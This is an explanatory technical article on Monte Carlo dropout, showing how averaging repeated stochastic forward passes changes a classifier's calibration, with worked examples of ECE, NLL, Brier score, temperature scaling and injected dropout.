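# Averaging Repeated Stochastic Forward Passes at Test Time: Uncertainty and Calibration Without Retraining

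## What are repeated stochastic forward passes, and what is calibration?

A neural network classifier normally runs once on each input, and running it again would return the same probabilities. With repeated stochastic forward passes, the trained network runs several times on the same input while random noise disturbs some of its parts. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and the disagreement between them is a measure of uncertainty. The noise usually comes from dropout, which many networks otherwise use only during training. The weights do not change, so the method needs no retraining.

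Averaging repeated stochastic forward passes is meant to reduce overconfidence. In an invented example, a classifier labels customer reviews as positive or negative. On most new reviews, it gives its chosen label a probability of about 95%, but only 80% of those labels match the ones people gave. A firm that skips human review when confidence is above 90% would expect one in twenty of these labels to be wrong, but one in five would be.

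### Where the 95% comes from

The last layer of such a network produces one number per class, the logit, which may be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2.94 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" have exponentials of 18.9 and 1, so softmax gives "positive" a probability of 18.9/19.9, or 0.95. The highest probability is the prediction's confidence. Softmax doesn't guarantee that this confidence matches how often the network is right.

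The review classifier is a fine-tuned network, meaning one that was first trained on a large general body of data and then trained further on a smaller labelled set for one task. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, for example, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) took RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on English text, and added a fully connected layer with random starting weights and an output layer. They then trained the whole network on pairs of database records labelled by whether the two records described the same thing.

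Training can inflate confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence on them. They observed this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same test images got worse, so the network's probabilities became less reliable even as its accuracy improved. However, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, describe the evidence on calibration as conflicting and cite work in which ordinary networks are reasonably well calibrated.

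### Dropout and the T passes

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout against overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit accidents of its training data. Each time a training example comes up, dropout sets every unit in a layer to zero with probability p, independently of the others. No unit can then rely on particular other units being present. In the form now common, dropout also multiplies the surviving units by 1/(1−p):

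h̃ᵢ = mᵢ hᵢ / (1−p), where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

The rescaling keeps each unit's average output the same. With p = 0.1, an output of 0.9 becomes 0 in one case out of ten and 1.0 in the other nine, which averages to 0.9. The *Dropout* module in the PyTorch software library follows this rule, with a default p of 0.5. In evaluation mode it returns its input unchanged, so an ordinary run in that mode is a deterministic pass.

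*Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) explains that older papers leave the remaining units unscaled during training and multiply outputs or weights by 1−p afterwards, which has the same effect. The meaning of p also varies between papers. In *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), p is the probability of keeping a unit, so a value of 0.8 means that dropout removes 20% of the units.

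MC dropout, short for Monte Carlo dropout, works as follows.

1. Keep the trained weights fixed and switch dropout back on.
2. Run the input through the network T times, with a fresh random choice of dropped units each time. Each run is a stochastic pass, and pass t gives its own probabilities pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾.
3. Average the probabilities over the passes: p̄ₖ = (1/T) Σₜ pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾. The class with the highest value in this mean prediction is the label, and that value is the confidence.
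4. Record the spread between the passes. One measure is the variance, (1/T) Σₜ (pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ − p̄ₖ)². Another is mutual information: the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the single passes, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution divides its probability among the classes.

Suppose the deterministic pass gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and five stochastic passes give 0.97, 0.88, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90. The mean prediction is 0.88 and the variance is 0.0092, which is a standard deviation of about 0.10. Five passes at exactly 0.88 would give the same mean with zero variance. The mean and variance therefore provide different information, and one may be useful where the other is not.

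Before the method was called MC dropout, Hinton and colleagues described dropout as a form of model averaging that takes little computation, because each choice of dropped units leaves a different smaller network and all these networks share their weights. Srivastava and colleagues tried the explicit average on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They needed about 50 sampled networks to match the error rate of one deterministic pass, and beyond 50 the average was better by much less than one standard deviation. On that evidence, accuracy is a poor reason to run the extra passes, and the reason has to be better probabilities or the spread. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, introduced the name MC dropout and gave a Bayesian argument for treating the spread as uncertainty. They also noted that the passes can run in parallel, which saves time, though the total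 computation still grows with T.

### Calibration and how to score it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence:

P(prediction is right | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. Confidence varies continuously, so a test set rarely has many predictions with exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence.

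Expected calibration error, or ECE, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here is the calculation for 1,000 predictions of the review classifier. With two classes, the confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so three bins cover the range from 0.5 to 1.

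| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 560 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.105 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13, which is high, but real networks come close to it or exceed it. Guo and colleagues found values between 0.04 and 0.10 on most of their datasets and 0.165 for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100. *UAT-LITE* (2026) reports an average of 0.107 for fine-tuned BERT, a relative of RoBERTa, before any correction. The record-matching classifiers of Kamsteeg and colleagues had values of only 0.004 to 0.055, so a fine-tuned network may need very little correction.

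ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If 90 of the 100 predictions in the lowest bin were right instead of 55, that bin would be underconfident by 0.30 and the ECE would rise to 0.155. Putting all 1,000 predictions into a single bin would then reduce the ECE to 0.095, because the underconfidence would cancel part of the overconfidence. Very fine bins hold so few predictions that their accuracies are mostly noise, and some bins may be empty. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, sorts nine predictions into ten bins and finds half the bins empty. Small differences in ECE between two methods are therefore suspect, especially on small test sets.

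A more serious weakness is that a useless classifier can get a perfect score. If a test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and a model returns 50% for every one, all predictions fall into one bin with confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.5, so the ECE is zero. This can also happen with unbalanced data. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 also has an ECE of zero.

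Two other scores catch this. Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the average of −log p over the test set, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true class. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

Brier = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)², averaged over inputs, with yₖ = 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest

K is the number of classes. Some papers don't divide by K, which doubles the score in a two-class problem. Lower is better for both scores, and both are proper scoring rules, which means that, on average, a model gets its best score only by giving the true probabilities. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) stress in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that ECE has no such guarantee. Three simple classifiers on balanced two-class data show the difference (all logarithms are natural).

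| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| Always 95% confident, right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.640 | 0.183 |
| Always 80% confident, right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.160 |

The coin-flipping model ties for the best ECE of the three models, but it has the worst NLL and Brier score, behind even the overconfident classifier.

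The Brier score also splits into three parts, which Ovadia and colleagues write as uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of labels and is 0.25 for balanced data. Resolution is higher when the predictions separate the classes better, and reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. If the mistakes fall evenly on both classes, the overconfident classifier's Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.1825, and perfect calibration would remove only the 0.0225.

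NLL and the Brier score also have weaknesses. NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Assigning the true class a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9, about ten times the loss at a probability of 0.5, so a few inputs can determine the result of a comparison. The Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

### Two yardsticks: temperature scaling and deep ensembles

Temperature scaling repairs overconfidence by dividing all logits by one positive number τ, the temperature, before softmax:

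pₖ(τ) = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A τ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a τ below 1 sharpens them. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. To find τ, one minimises NLL on labelled data that the network did not see in training. For a classifier that always gives 95% and is right 80% of the time, this gives τ = 2.12, which shrinks the logit from 2.94 to 1.39 so that softmax returns 0.80. Judging by the bin averages, the review classifier's three bins would need temperatures of about 2.0, 1.6 and 2.1, so no single τ can fit all three exactly.

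*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling back at least to a 1958 calibration test by the statistician David Cox. The paper also shows that the fit has a unique solution if the calibration set contains at least one misclassified example. If the set contains no mistakes, the fit drives τ towards zero and the confidence towards 100%. This is a real danger when there are few labelled examples, and forbidding values of τ below 1 is a simple safeguard. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation at test time, so it is the natural alternative to a method that multiplies the number of runs.

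Deep ensembles are among the methods that need the most compute, because they require training several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains each network, five by default, on the full training set with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, then takes the plain average of their probabilities. MC dropout averages in the same way, but over networks that share one set of weights, so comparing it with a deep ensemble shows what separate training would add.

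When an ensemble is made of fine-tuned networks, its members often share a pretrained starting point. Kamsteeg and colleagues had the members share even more, varying only the small layers on top of RoBERTa to avoid running the large model five times per pair of records. This takes less compute than the original ensemble method, but the members probably differ less from one another.

### Three questions to keep apart

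Papers on uncertainty often report evidence about one property and draw conclusions about another. ECE, NLL and the Brier score are metrics for assessing whether the probabilities are calibrated. It takes separate evidence to show whether mistakes rank above correct predictions in uncertainty, or whether the passes make the same mistakes.

Ranking matters to anyone who wants to send doubtful cases to a human. The usual measure is the error-detection AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The review classifier's AUROC is 0.59 if all predictions in a bin are treated as equally confident and ties count as half. Replacing the confidence in each bin with the accuracy there (0.55, 0.70 and 0.80) lowers the ECE from 0.13 to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.59,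 because the predictions stay in the same order. Temperature scaling also preserves this order in any two-class problem, since dividing by τ cannot change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

Overlap between the confidence histograms of right and wrong predictions is evidence of poor ranking, though Kamsteeg and colleagues take it as a sign of miscalibration. A classifier that gives 80% confidence to every prediction and is right 80% of the time has complete overlap and perfect calibration. Grefsrud and colleagues distinguish calibration from the behaviour of the uncertainty, and their results support the distinction. On synthetic two-class data, all six of their algorithms, including MC dropout, were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the neural-network methods consistently indicated a lack of evidence on inputs far from the training data.

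Averaging corrects more errors when the passes make different mistakes. Suppose three passes are each wrong on 20% of the reviews. A majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of them if the passes' errors are independent, but still on 20% if the passes all fail on the same reviews. The correlation between passes, ρ, measures how closely the errors of two passes vary together across inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite a classic bound on the error of random forests, which average many decision trees. The bound depends on the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them. Passes through one network share every weight, so ρ is likely to be high.

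This ρ is easy to confuse with the uncertainty–error correlation, which describes how reliably higher uncertainty marks the inputs the network gets wrong. A high uncertainty–error correlation makes mistakes easier to find, whereas a high ρ limits the benefit of further passes.

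## What does averaging several passes do to the predicted probabilities?

Averaging usually makes the predicted probabilities less extreme, because softmax is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1. When a network is confident, noise that raises the winning logit barely raises its probability, while noise that lowers the logit by the same amount reduces the probability more. The passes therefore scatter further below the deterministic prediction than above it, so their mean is lower than that prediction.

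### Noise on the logit acts as a temperature

With two classes, only the difference z between the two logits matters, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Suppose that dropout adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to z, with mean zero and variance s². With many passes, the mean prediction approaches the average of σ over this noise. The average has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation:

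mean prediction ≈ σ( z / √(1 + πs²/8) )

A textbook, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), derives it in three steps.

1. Replace σ(a) with Φ(λa), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number falls below x. At zero, the sigmoid has slope 1/4 and Φ(λa) has slope λ/√(2π), so the slopes match if λ = √(π/8), or about 0.63.
2. Average Φ(λa) over a Gaussian with mean z and variance s². The noise in a adds λ²s² to the variance of 1 that the standard Gaussian number already has, so the result is Φ(λz/√(1 + λ²s²)).
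3. Turn Φ back into a sigmoid with the same replacement. The λ in front of z disappears and λ² = π/8 remains under the root.

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the approximation to papers from 1990 and 1992. For a logit of z = 3, the approximation gives these values.

| Noise s | Divisor √(1 + πs²/8) | Mean prediction, by the formula | Mean prediction, by numerical integration |
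|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.927 | 0.931 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.867 | 0.870 |

The divisor acts like τ in temperature scaling, except that it differs from input to input. If two reviews both have a logit of 3, but the noise has standard deviations of 1 and 2, their mean predictions are about 0.93 and 0.87. Temperature scaling would give both the same probability. The varying divisor is an advantage if the noise is larger on the inputs that the network tends to get wrong. If it isn't, averaging takes more computation than temperature scaling and has no advantage over it.

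Averaging over modest noise lowers confidence only modestly. The classifier that was 95% confident and right 80% of the time needed its logit divided by τ = 2.12 to match its accuracy. For averaging to have the same effect, the standard deviation s of the logit across passes would have to be about 3, as large as the logit itself, and about one pass in six would then choose the other label.

Kristiadi and colleagues use the formula to study inputs far from the training data. Their networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers makes the logit grow without limit and the confidence approach 1. Gaussian noise on the weights can keep the confidence from approaching 1, which dividing by a fixed τ cannot do, because the noise in the logit grows along with the logit. For example, if z and s start at 3 and 2 and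 grow in proportion, the formula never gives more than 0.92.

Dropout only roughly fits these assumptions. Its noise isn't exactly Gaussian, and in a deep network the passes' logits need not centre on the deterministic logit z. With noise centred on z, the mean prediction always keeps the deterministic label. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that MC dropout lacks this guarantee, so it can change the label as well as the confidence.

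### The entropy of the mean prediction

Entropy gives another view of the softening, and one that makes no assumption about the noise. Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives

entropy of the mean prediction = average entropy of the passes + mutual information

The mutual information can also be written as an average distance between the passes and their mean:

mutual information = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ log( pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ / p̄ₖ )

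The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the pass's prediction and the mean prediction are identical. The entropy of the mean prediction is therefore at least as high as the average entropy of the individual passes.

Suppose three passes give probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 that a review is positive. Their entropies are 0.056, 0.199 and 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which average 0.288. The mean probability is 0.88, and its entropy is 0.367 nats. The mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, 0.078 nats (0.079 if calculated from the rounded figures).

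The equation compares the mean only with the passes it averages. The deterministic pass may have more or less entropy than the mean. The mean can also have higher entropy than the passes do on average without being less confident. In the example, all three passes favour "positive", and their average confidence is 0.88, the same as the mean's. The mean is less confident than the average pass only if some passes disagree about which label is most likely.

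### What averaging guarantees

NLL and the Brier score, for which lower is better, are convex functions of the predicted probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the score of the mean prediction is therefore never higher than the average score of the individual passes. This holds for every input, whichever label is correct, and so for any test set.

If the review in the example is positive, the average NLL of the individual passes is 0.139, and the NLL of their mean prediction is 0.128. If it is negative, the values are 2.935 and 2.120. Averaging reduces the loss far more when the network is wrong, because a pass that gives the true class a probability of only 1% has a very high loss.

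For the Brier score, the size of the gain is known exactly. Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, apply an older result about ensembles to MC dropout with two classes:

Brier score of the mean = average Brier score of the passes − variance between the passes

In the example, the variance is 0.0165, and the average score falls by that amount, from 0.0309 to 0.0144 if the review is positive and from 0.7909 to 0.7744 if it is negative.

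However, someone who doesn't average would run the deterministic pass, not a randomly chosen stochastic one, and the mean is not guaranteed to beat the deterministic pass. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (Melis, Blundell and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on networks trained with dropout. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the deterministic pass had an NLL of 0.070 and the mean prediction 0.100. On Penn Treebank, where a network predicts the next word in English text, the mean was slightly better, at 4.080 against 4.110.

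Melis and colleagues explain why the deterministic pass is hard to beat. Dropout training minimises the average NLL of single stochastic passes, and by Jensen's inequality this average is an upper bound on the NLL of the mean prediction. The bound is tighter when the passes vary less, and exact when they don't vary at all. The researchers reduced the dropout rate of one trained network in ten steps at test time, and the fit to the training text improved at every step and was best for the deterministic pass.

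Averaging several passes is not guaranteed to reduce expected calibration error (ECE), even relative to the average ECE of the individual passes. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example with two predictors that each output either 0.25 or 0.75.

| The two predictions | Share of inputs | Share of these that are positive | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
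| both 0.25 | 1/4 | 0% | 0.25 |
| one of each | 1/2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| both 0.75 | 1/4 | 100% | 0.75 |

Each predictor is perfectly calibrated. When the first one predicts 0.25, half of those inputs have no chance of being positive and half have a 50% chance, so 25% are positive overall. The mean of the two predictions is underconfident, because inputs with a mean of 0.25 are never positive and inputs with a mean of 0.75 always are. Averaging raises the ECE from 0 to 0.125 but improves the NLL from 0.562 to 0.490 and the Brier score from 0.188 to 0.156. Two passes through one network would rarely contain this much separate information, so the effect should normally be smaller.

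Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, subtract the average of p(1−p) from the Brier score of a two-class predictor, where p is the predicted probability of one class. The difference is zero if the predictor is calibrated, and lower values indicate less confidence relative to accuracy. Averaging several predictors reduces this difference by exactly twice the variance between them. If single stochastic passes are calibrated but differ from each other, their mean must therefore be underconfident.

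More diverse passes reduce the Brier score if the accuracy of the single passes stays the same, but the gain may come from resolution, the part of the score that rewards separating the classes. In the example above, resolution improves from 0.063 to 0.125, while the penalty for miscalibration rises from 0 to 0.031. The Brier equation therefore doesn't fully support Zhang and colleagues' argument that more diversity reduces calibration error under the same condition.

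### Why the same softening can help or harm

Averaging can improve or worsen calibration, depending on the network's accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives every review a logit of 3 in favour of its chosen label, and the noise has s = 2. Its confidence is 0.953 in a deterministic pass and 0.870 after averaging many stochastic passes. If 80% of the labels are right, the network is overconfident, and averaging reduces the ECE from 0.153 to 0.070. If 98% are right, the network is already slightly underconfident, and averaging raises the ECE from 0.027 to 0.110.

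Image networks are often overconfident, and Zhang and colleagues found that MC dropout with 30 passes greatly improved their calibration. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, its ECE was 0.016, against 0.045 for a deterministic network. On CIFAR-100, the values were 0.093 and 0.157. Some of this gain may come from training rather than averaging, because the deterministic networks were trained without dropout in their convolutional layers.

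Averaging can worsen calibration when the training method makes a network less confident. One such method is mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared twenty single dropout models with their average. Averaging raised the ECE from 0.066 to 0.076 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.049 to 0.091 on CIFAR-100.

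*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with 20-pass MC dropout, deep ensembles and a lower-compute ensemble whose members share most of their weights. Adding mixup made all three more accurate but worse calibrated. Label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the true class to the others, also worsened the calibration of all three, especially when it moved more of the probability. Before using MC dropout, it is therefore worth checking on held-out data whether the deterministic pass is overconfident.

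In the language models of Melis and colleagues, averaging softened the predicted probabilities, which improved some predictions and worsened others. On Penn Treebank, it reduced the negative log-likelihood from 9.20 to 8.97 for words with a frequency below 20, but raised it from 1.58 to 1.68 for the most common words. The network had been giving rare words too little probability, and averaging moved some towards them.

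If softening explains the gain, applying a temperature should provide most of it. Melis and colleagues tested this, measuring perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per word (lower is better).

| Prediction | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic pass | 58.6 | 65.9 |
| Mean prediction | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Deterministic pass with a fitted τ | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| Mean prediction with 80% of the training dropout rate | 55.3 | 63.7 |

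Fitting a single temperature worked better than plain averaging on both text datasets. Averaging did better only when the researchers also tuned the dropout rate, and then by less than one point. The best temperature for the plain averaged prediction was slightly below 1, which suggests that averaging had softened the probabilities a little too much.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

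Some papers average the logits from the passes and then apply softmax once. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) notes that adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Averaging logits therefore gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities removes most of the softening. If the noisy logits are centred on z, they average to z, and the prediction stays at 0.953 however large the noise is. For the passes at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, the average logit is 2.80, which gives a probability of 0.942, compared with 0.88 from averaging the probabilities.

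Melis and colleagues show that averaging logits also has a guarantee for NLL. In the example, it lowers NLL by 0.080 relative to the average pass, whichever label is correct. Averaging probabilities lowers NLL by only 0.012 if the review is positive, but by 0.815 if it is negative. Averaging probabilities is therefore better on such inputs unless more than about 91% of them are positive.

Averaging logits can make the Brier score worse than the average of the individual passes' scores. Suppose three passes give a negative review probabilities of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20 of being positive. The average probability is 0.46, which gives the right label. Averaging the logits gives a probability of 0.65 and the wrong label, because the one very confident pass outweighs the other two. The Brier score is then 0.419, while the three passes' scores average 0.353.

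The deterministic pass approximates averaged logits. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, explain that the two are identical for a single softmax layer and only approximately equal in deeper networks with ReLU units. To test the approximation, they used networks with 20 hidden units, small enough to run all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of dropped units. On seven two-class tasks, with 50 networks each, the deterministic pass and the full average of the logits did not differ significantly in test error. Averaging the probabilities instead never changed the error by more than 0.75 percentage points.

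These results concern only the predicted label, which can stay the same even when the probabilities differ. In the MNIST experiment of Melis and colleagues, averaged logits had an NLL of 0.088, roughly midway between the deterministic pass and averaged probabilities. Even so, averaging logits uses the compute of many passes to produce something close to the deterministic pass, so it should change confidence little.

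In ordinary ensembles, averaging logits sometimes works better than averaging probabilities. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), averaging logits gave the highest accuracy for every ensemble size from two to eight on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of acted emotions. Averaging probabilities gave the lowest, and calibrating each network first gave results in between. The ensembles combined separate networks for sound and for video, whose logits can have different scales. Logits from repeated passes through one network share a scale, so this result may not carry over to MC dropout, and it is about accuracy rather than calibration.

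The order also matters when one combines averaging with temperature scaling. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) warns that applying a temperature to each member before averaging can change the label. With the passes at 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20, dividing each logit by 2 raises the mean from 0.46 to 0.53 and so changes the label. Applying the temperature after averaging always preserves the label. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first for deep ensembles, because a temperature fitted to the averaged prediction can also correct any underconfidence from averaging.

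### Separating the noise from the averaging

MC dropout switches on the noise and then averages over it. Comparing the deterministic pass with one stochastic pass (T = 1) measures the effect of the noise, and comparing T = 1 with, for example, T = 20 measures the effect of averaging. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gardoș, 2026) includes both comparisons, but many experiments report only the deterministic pass and the final average.

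The two effects can act in opposite directions, as they do for the classifier with z = 3 and s = 2. The values for one stochastic pass are averages over the random noise.

| Score | Share of labels right | Deterministic pass | One stochastic pass | Mean of many passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 80% | 0.649 | 0.782 | 0.520 |
| NLL | 98% | 0.109 | 0.242 | 0.177 |
| Brier | 80% | 0.183 | 0.200 | 0.165 |
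| Brier | 98% | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.032 |

The noise makes both scores worse for both classifiers. NLL must get worse whenever the noise is centred on the deterministic logit, because NLL is also convex in the logits. Averaging then improves the scores, mostly within the first few passes. The overconfident classifier ends up scoring better than its deterministic pass, while the underconfident one recovers only part of what it lost and still scores worse than its deterministic pass.

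The noise softens the predicted probabilities even without averaging. A single stochastic pass gives the chosen label a probability of 0.870 on average, the same as the mean of many passes. That probability varies widely between runs, and averaging removes the variation.

Real dropout noise may not be centred on the deterministic logit. If it tends to pull an overconfident network's logits towards zero, even a single stochastic pass could have a lower NLL than the deterministic pass. This can also happen by chance, especially on a small test set. A fair experiment therefore runs all three conditions on the same trained network and repeats the T = 1 condition with several random seeds.

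## Where does the randomness come from, and how much should there be?

The noise usually comes from the dropout used in training, but many trained networks contain no dropout, and other kinds of noise can be used instead. The amount of noise matters at least as much as the kind, because too little makes every pass return nearly the deterministic prediction, while too much impairs the network on every pass.

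### The sources of noise

Most methods use one of five kinds of noise.

| Source | What differs between passes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout from training | Which units are zero | The rate that worked against overfitting also gives a sensible spread |
| Inserted dropout | Which units are zero | The network can do without some units, although it never had to in training |
| Dropped weights | Which individual weights are zero | The same, for weights |
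| Gaussian noise | Small random amounts added to the weights or to the units' outputs | The noise level suits the scale of those weights or outputs |
| Batch-normalisation statistics | The mean and variance that standardise each unit's input | The network has batch normalisation, and its training data is still available |

Test-time augmentation is a related method that disturbs the input, for example by flipping an image, and leaves the network as it is.

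Dropout from training has the strongest justification, because the network has learned to work with units missing. The Bayesian argument of Gal and Ghahramani also starts from dropout training. However, the training rate need not produce the right amount of spread. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, calculated the variance for a single linear layer that learns to output a constant value ȳ from K units with dropout rate p:

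variance = K p (1−p) ȳ² / (K(1−p) + p)²

The formula doesn't include the number of training examples or how noisy they are. With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, it gives a variance of 0.050 for p = 0.2 and 0.199 for p = 0.5. Networks trained on a quiet dataset had variances of 0.058 at p = 0.2 and 0.214 at p = 0.5, while those trained on a much noisier dataset had variances of 0.076 and 0.249. The variance therefore depends mainly on the rate p and the size of the network, so users have to adjust the rate, usually by trying a grid of values.

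Dropout removes all of a unit's outgoing connections together. DropConnect, originally a training method, sets individual weights to zero, so a unit may lose some connections and keep others. Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, describe this as multiplying the weights by random zeros and ones. Their own method adds Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation proportional to that of the weights in the same layer. They add the noise both in training and at test time, as their Bayesian argument requires. The network can also learn the noise level, with an optional penalty to stop it from shrinking towards zero. Anyone who adds noise only at test time has to set its level by hand.

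Too much noise can ruin a network's accuracy. In *Make Me a BNN* (2023), adding Gaussian noise to the internal representation of a trained image network left its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 95.5% for standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1, but reduced it to 18.7% for a standard deviation of 1. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at the same three noise levels was 79.0%, 77.5% and 1.0%, and random guessing among the 100 classes would also score 1%.

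Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each unit's input and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, both values come from the current mini-batch, a small random group of examples processed together, so the output for one example depends on which others are in the batch. At test time, the network ordinarily uses fixed values from the whole training set. Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, restore this randomness by drawing a new mini-batch of training data for each pass and using its means and standard deviations.

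The batch size then determines the amount of noise. In a fully connected layer, the batch mean of a unit's input has a standard deviation about 18% as large as the input's own with 32 examples, and about 9% with 128. Teye and colleagues keep the batch size from training, so there is no rate to tune. Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Batch Normalization*, propose an approximation that takes less computation than processing the extra data. BERT and its relatives use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from a single input, so they lack this source of noise.

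### Inserting dropout into a finished network

In *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023) call dropout "injected" if it is added only after training and "embedded" if it was there from the start. Injection would make MC dropout usable on almost any published network.

Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, explain why applying dropout only at test time might work. A network with more parameters than it needs develops redundant representations of the kinds of input common in its training data. Dropping some units therefore changes its predictions for those inputs less than its predictions for rare ones. This is an intuition rather than a proof. Training with dropout also encourages redundancy directly, so a network trained without dropout may have less redundancy.

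Ledda and colleagues argue that injected dropout is useful only within a narrow range of rates. At lower rates, the passes vary far less than they should given the size of the network's errors, and at higher rates the predictions get worse. They tested this on regression, where a network predicts a number rather than a class, using eight small datasets, rates from 0.001 to 0.5, and networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. Injected dropout was more accurate than embedded dropout on average, because training such small networks with dropout made them underfit.

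A deep image network that counts people in crowds was much more sensitive. Its error rose exponentially over the same range of rates, so the researchers used rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At a rate of 0.001, a layer of 500 units loses an average of one unit every two passes.

Classifiers can be just as fragile. *Rate-In* (Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) took ResNet-18 networks already trained on medical images, inserted dropout after every residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it) and ran 30 passes per image. The table gives the accuracy at each dropout rate.

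| Dataset | No dropout | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cells, 8 classes | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Colorectal tissue, 9 classes | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Blood cells, 8 classes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

The same architecture works with a dropout rate of 0.10 on blood cells but fails at that rate on kidney cells. A rate that worked in one published experiment is therefore a poor guide for another network, even one with the same architecture.

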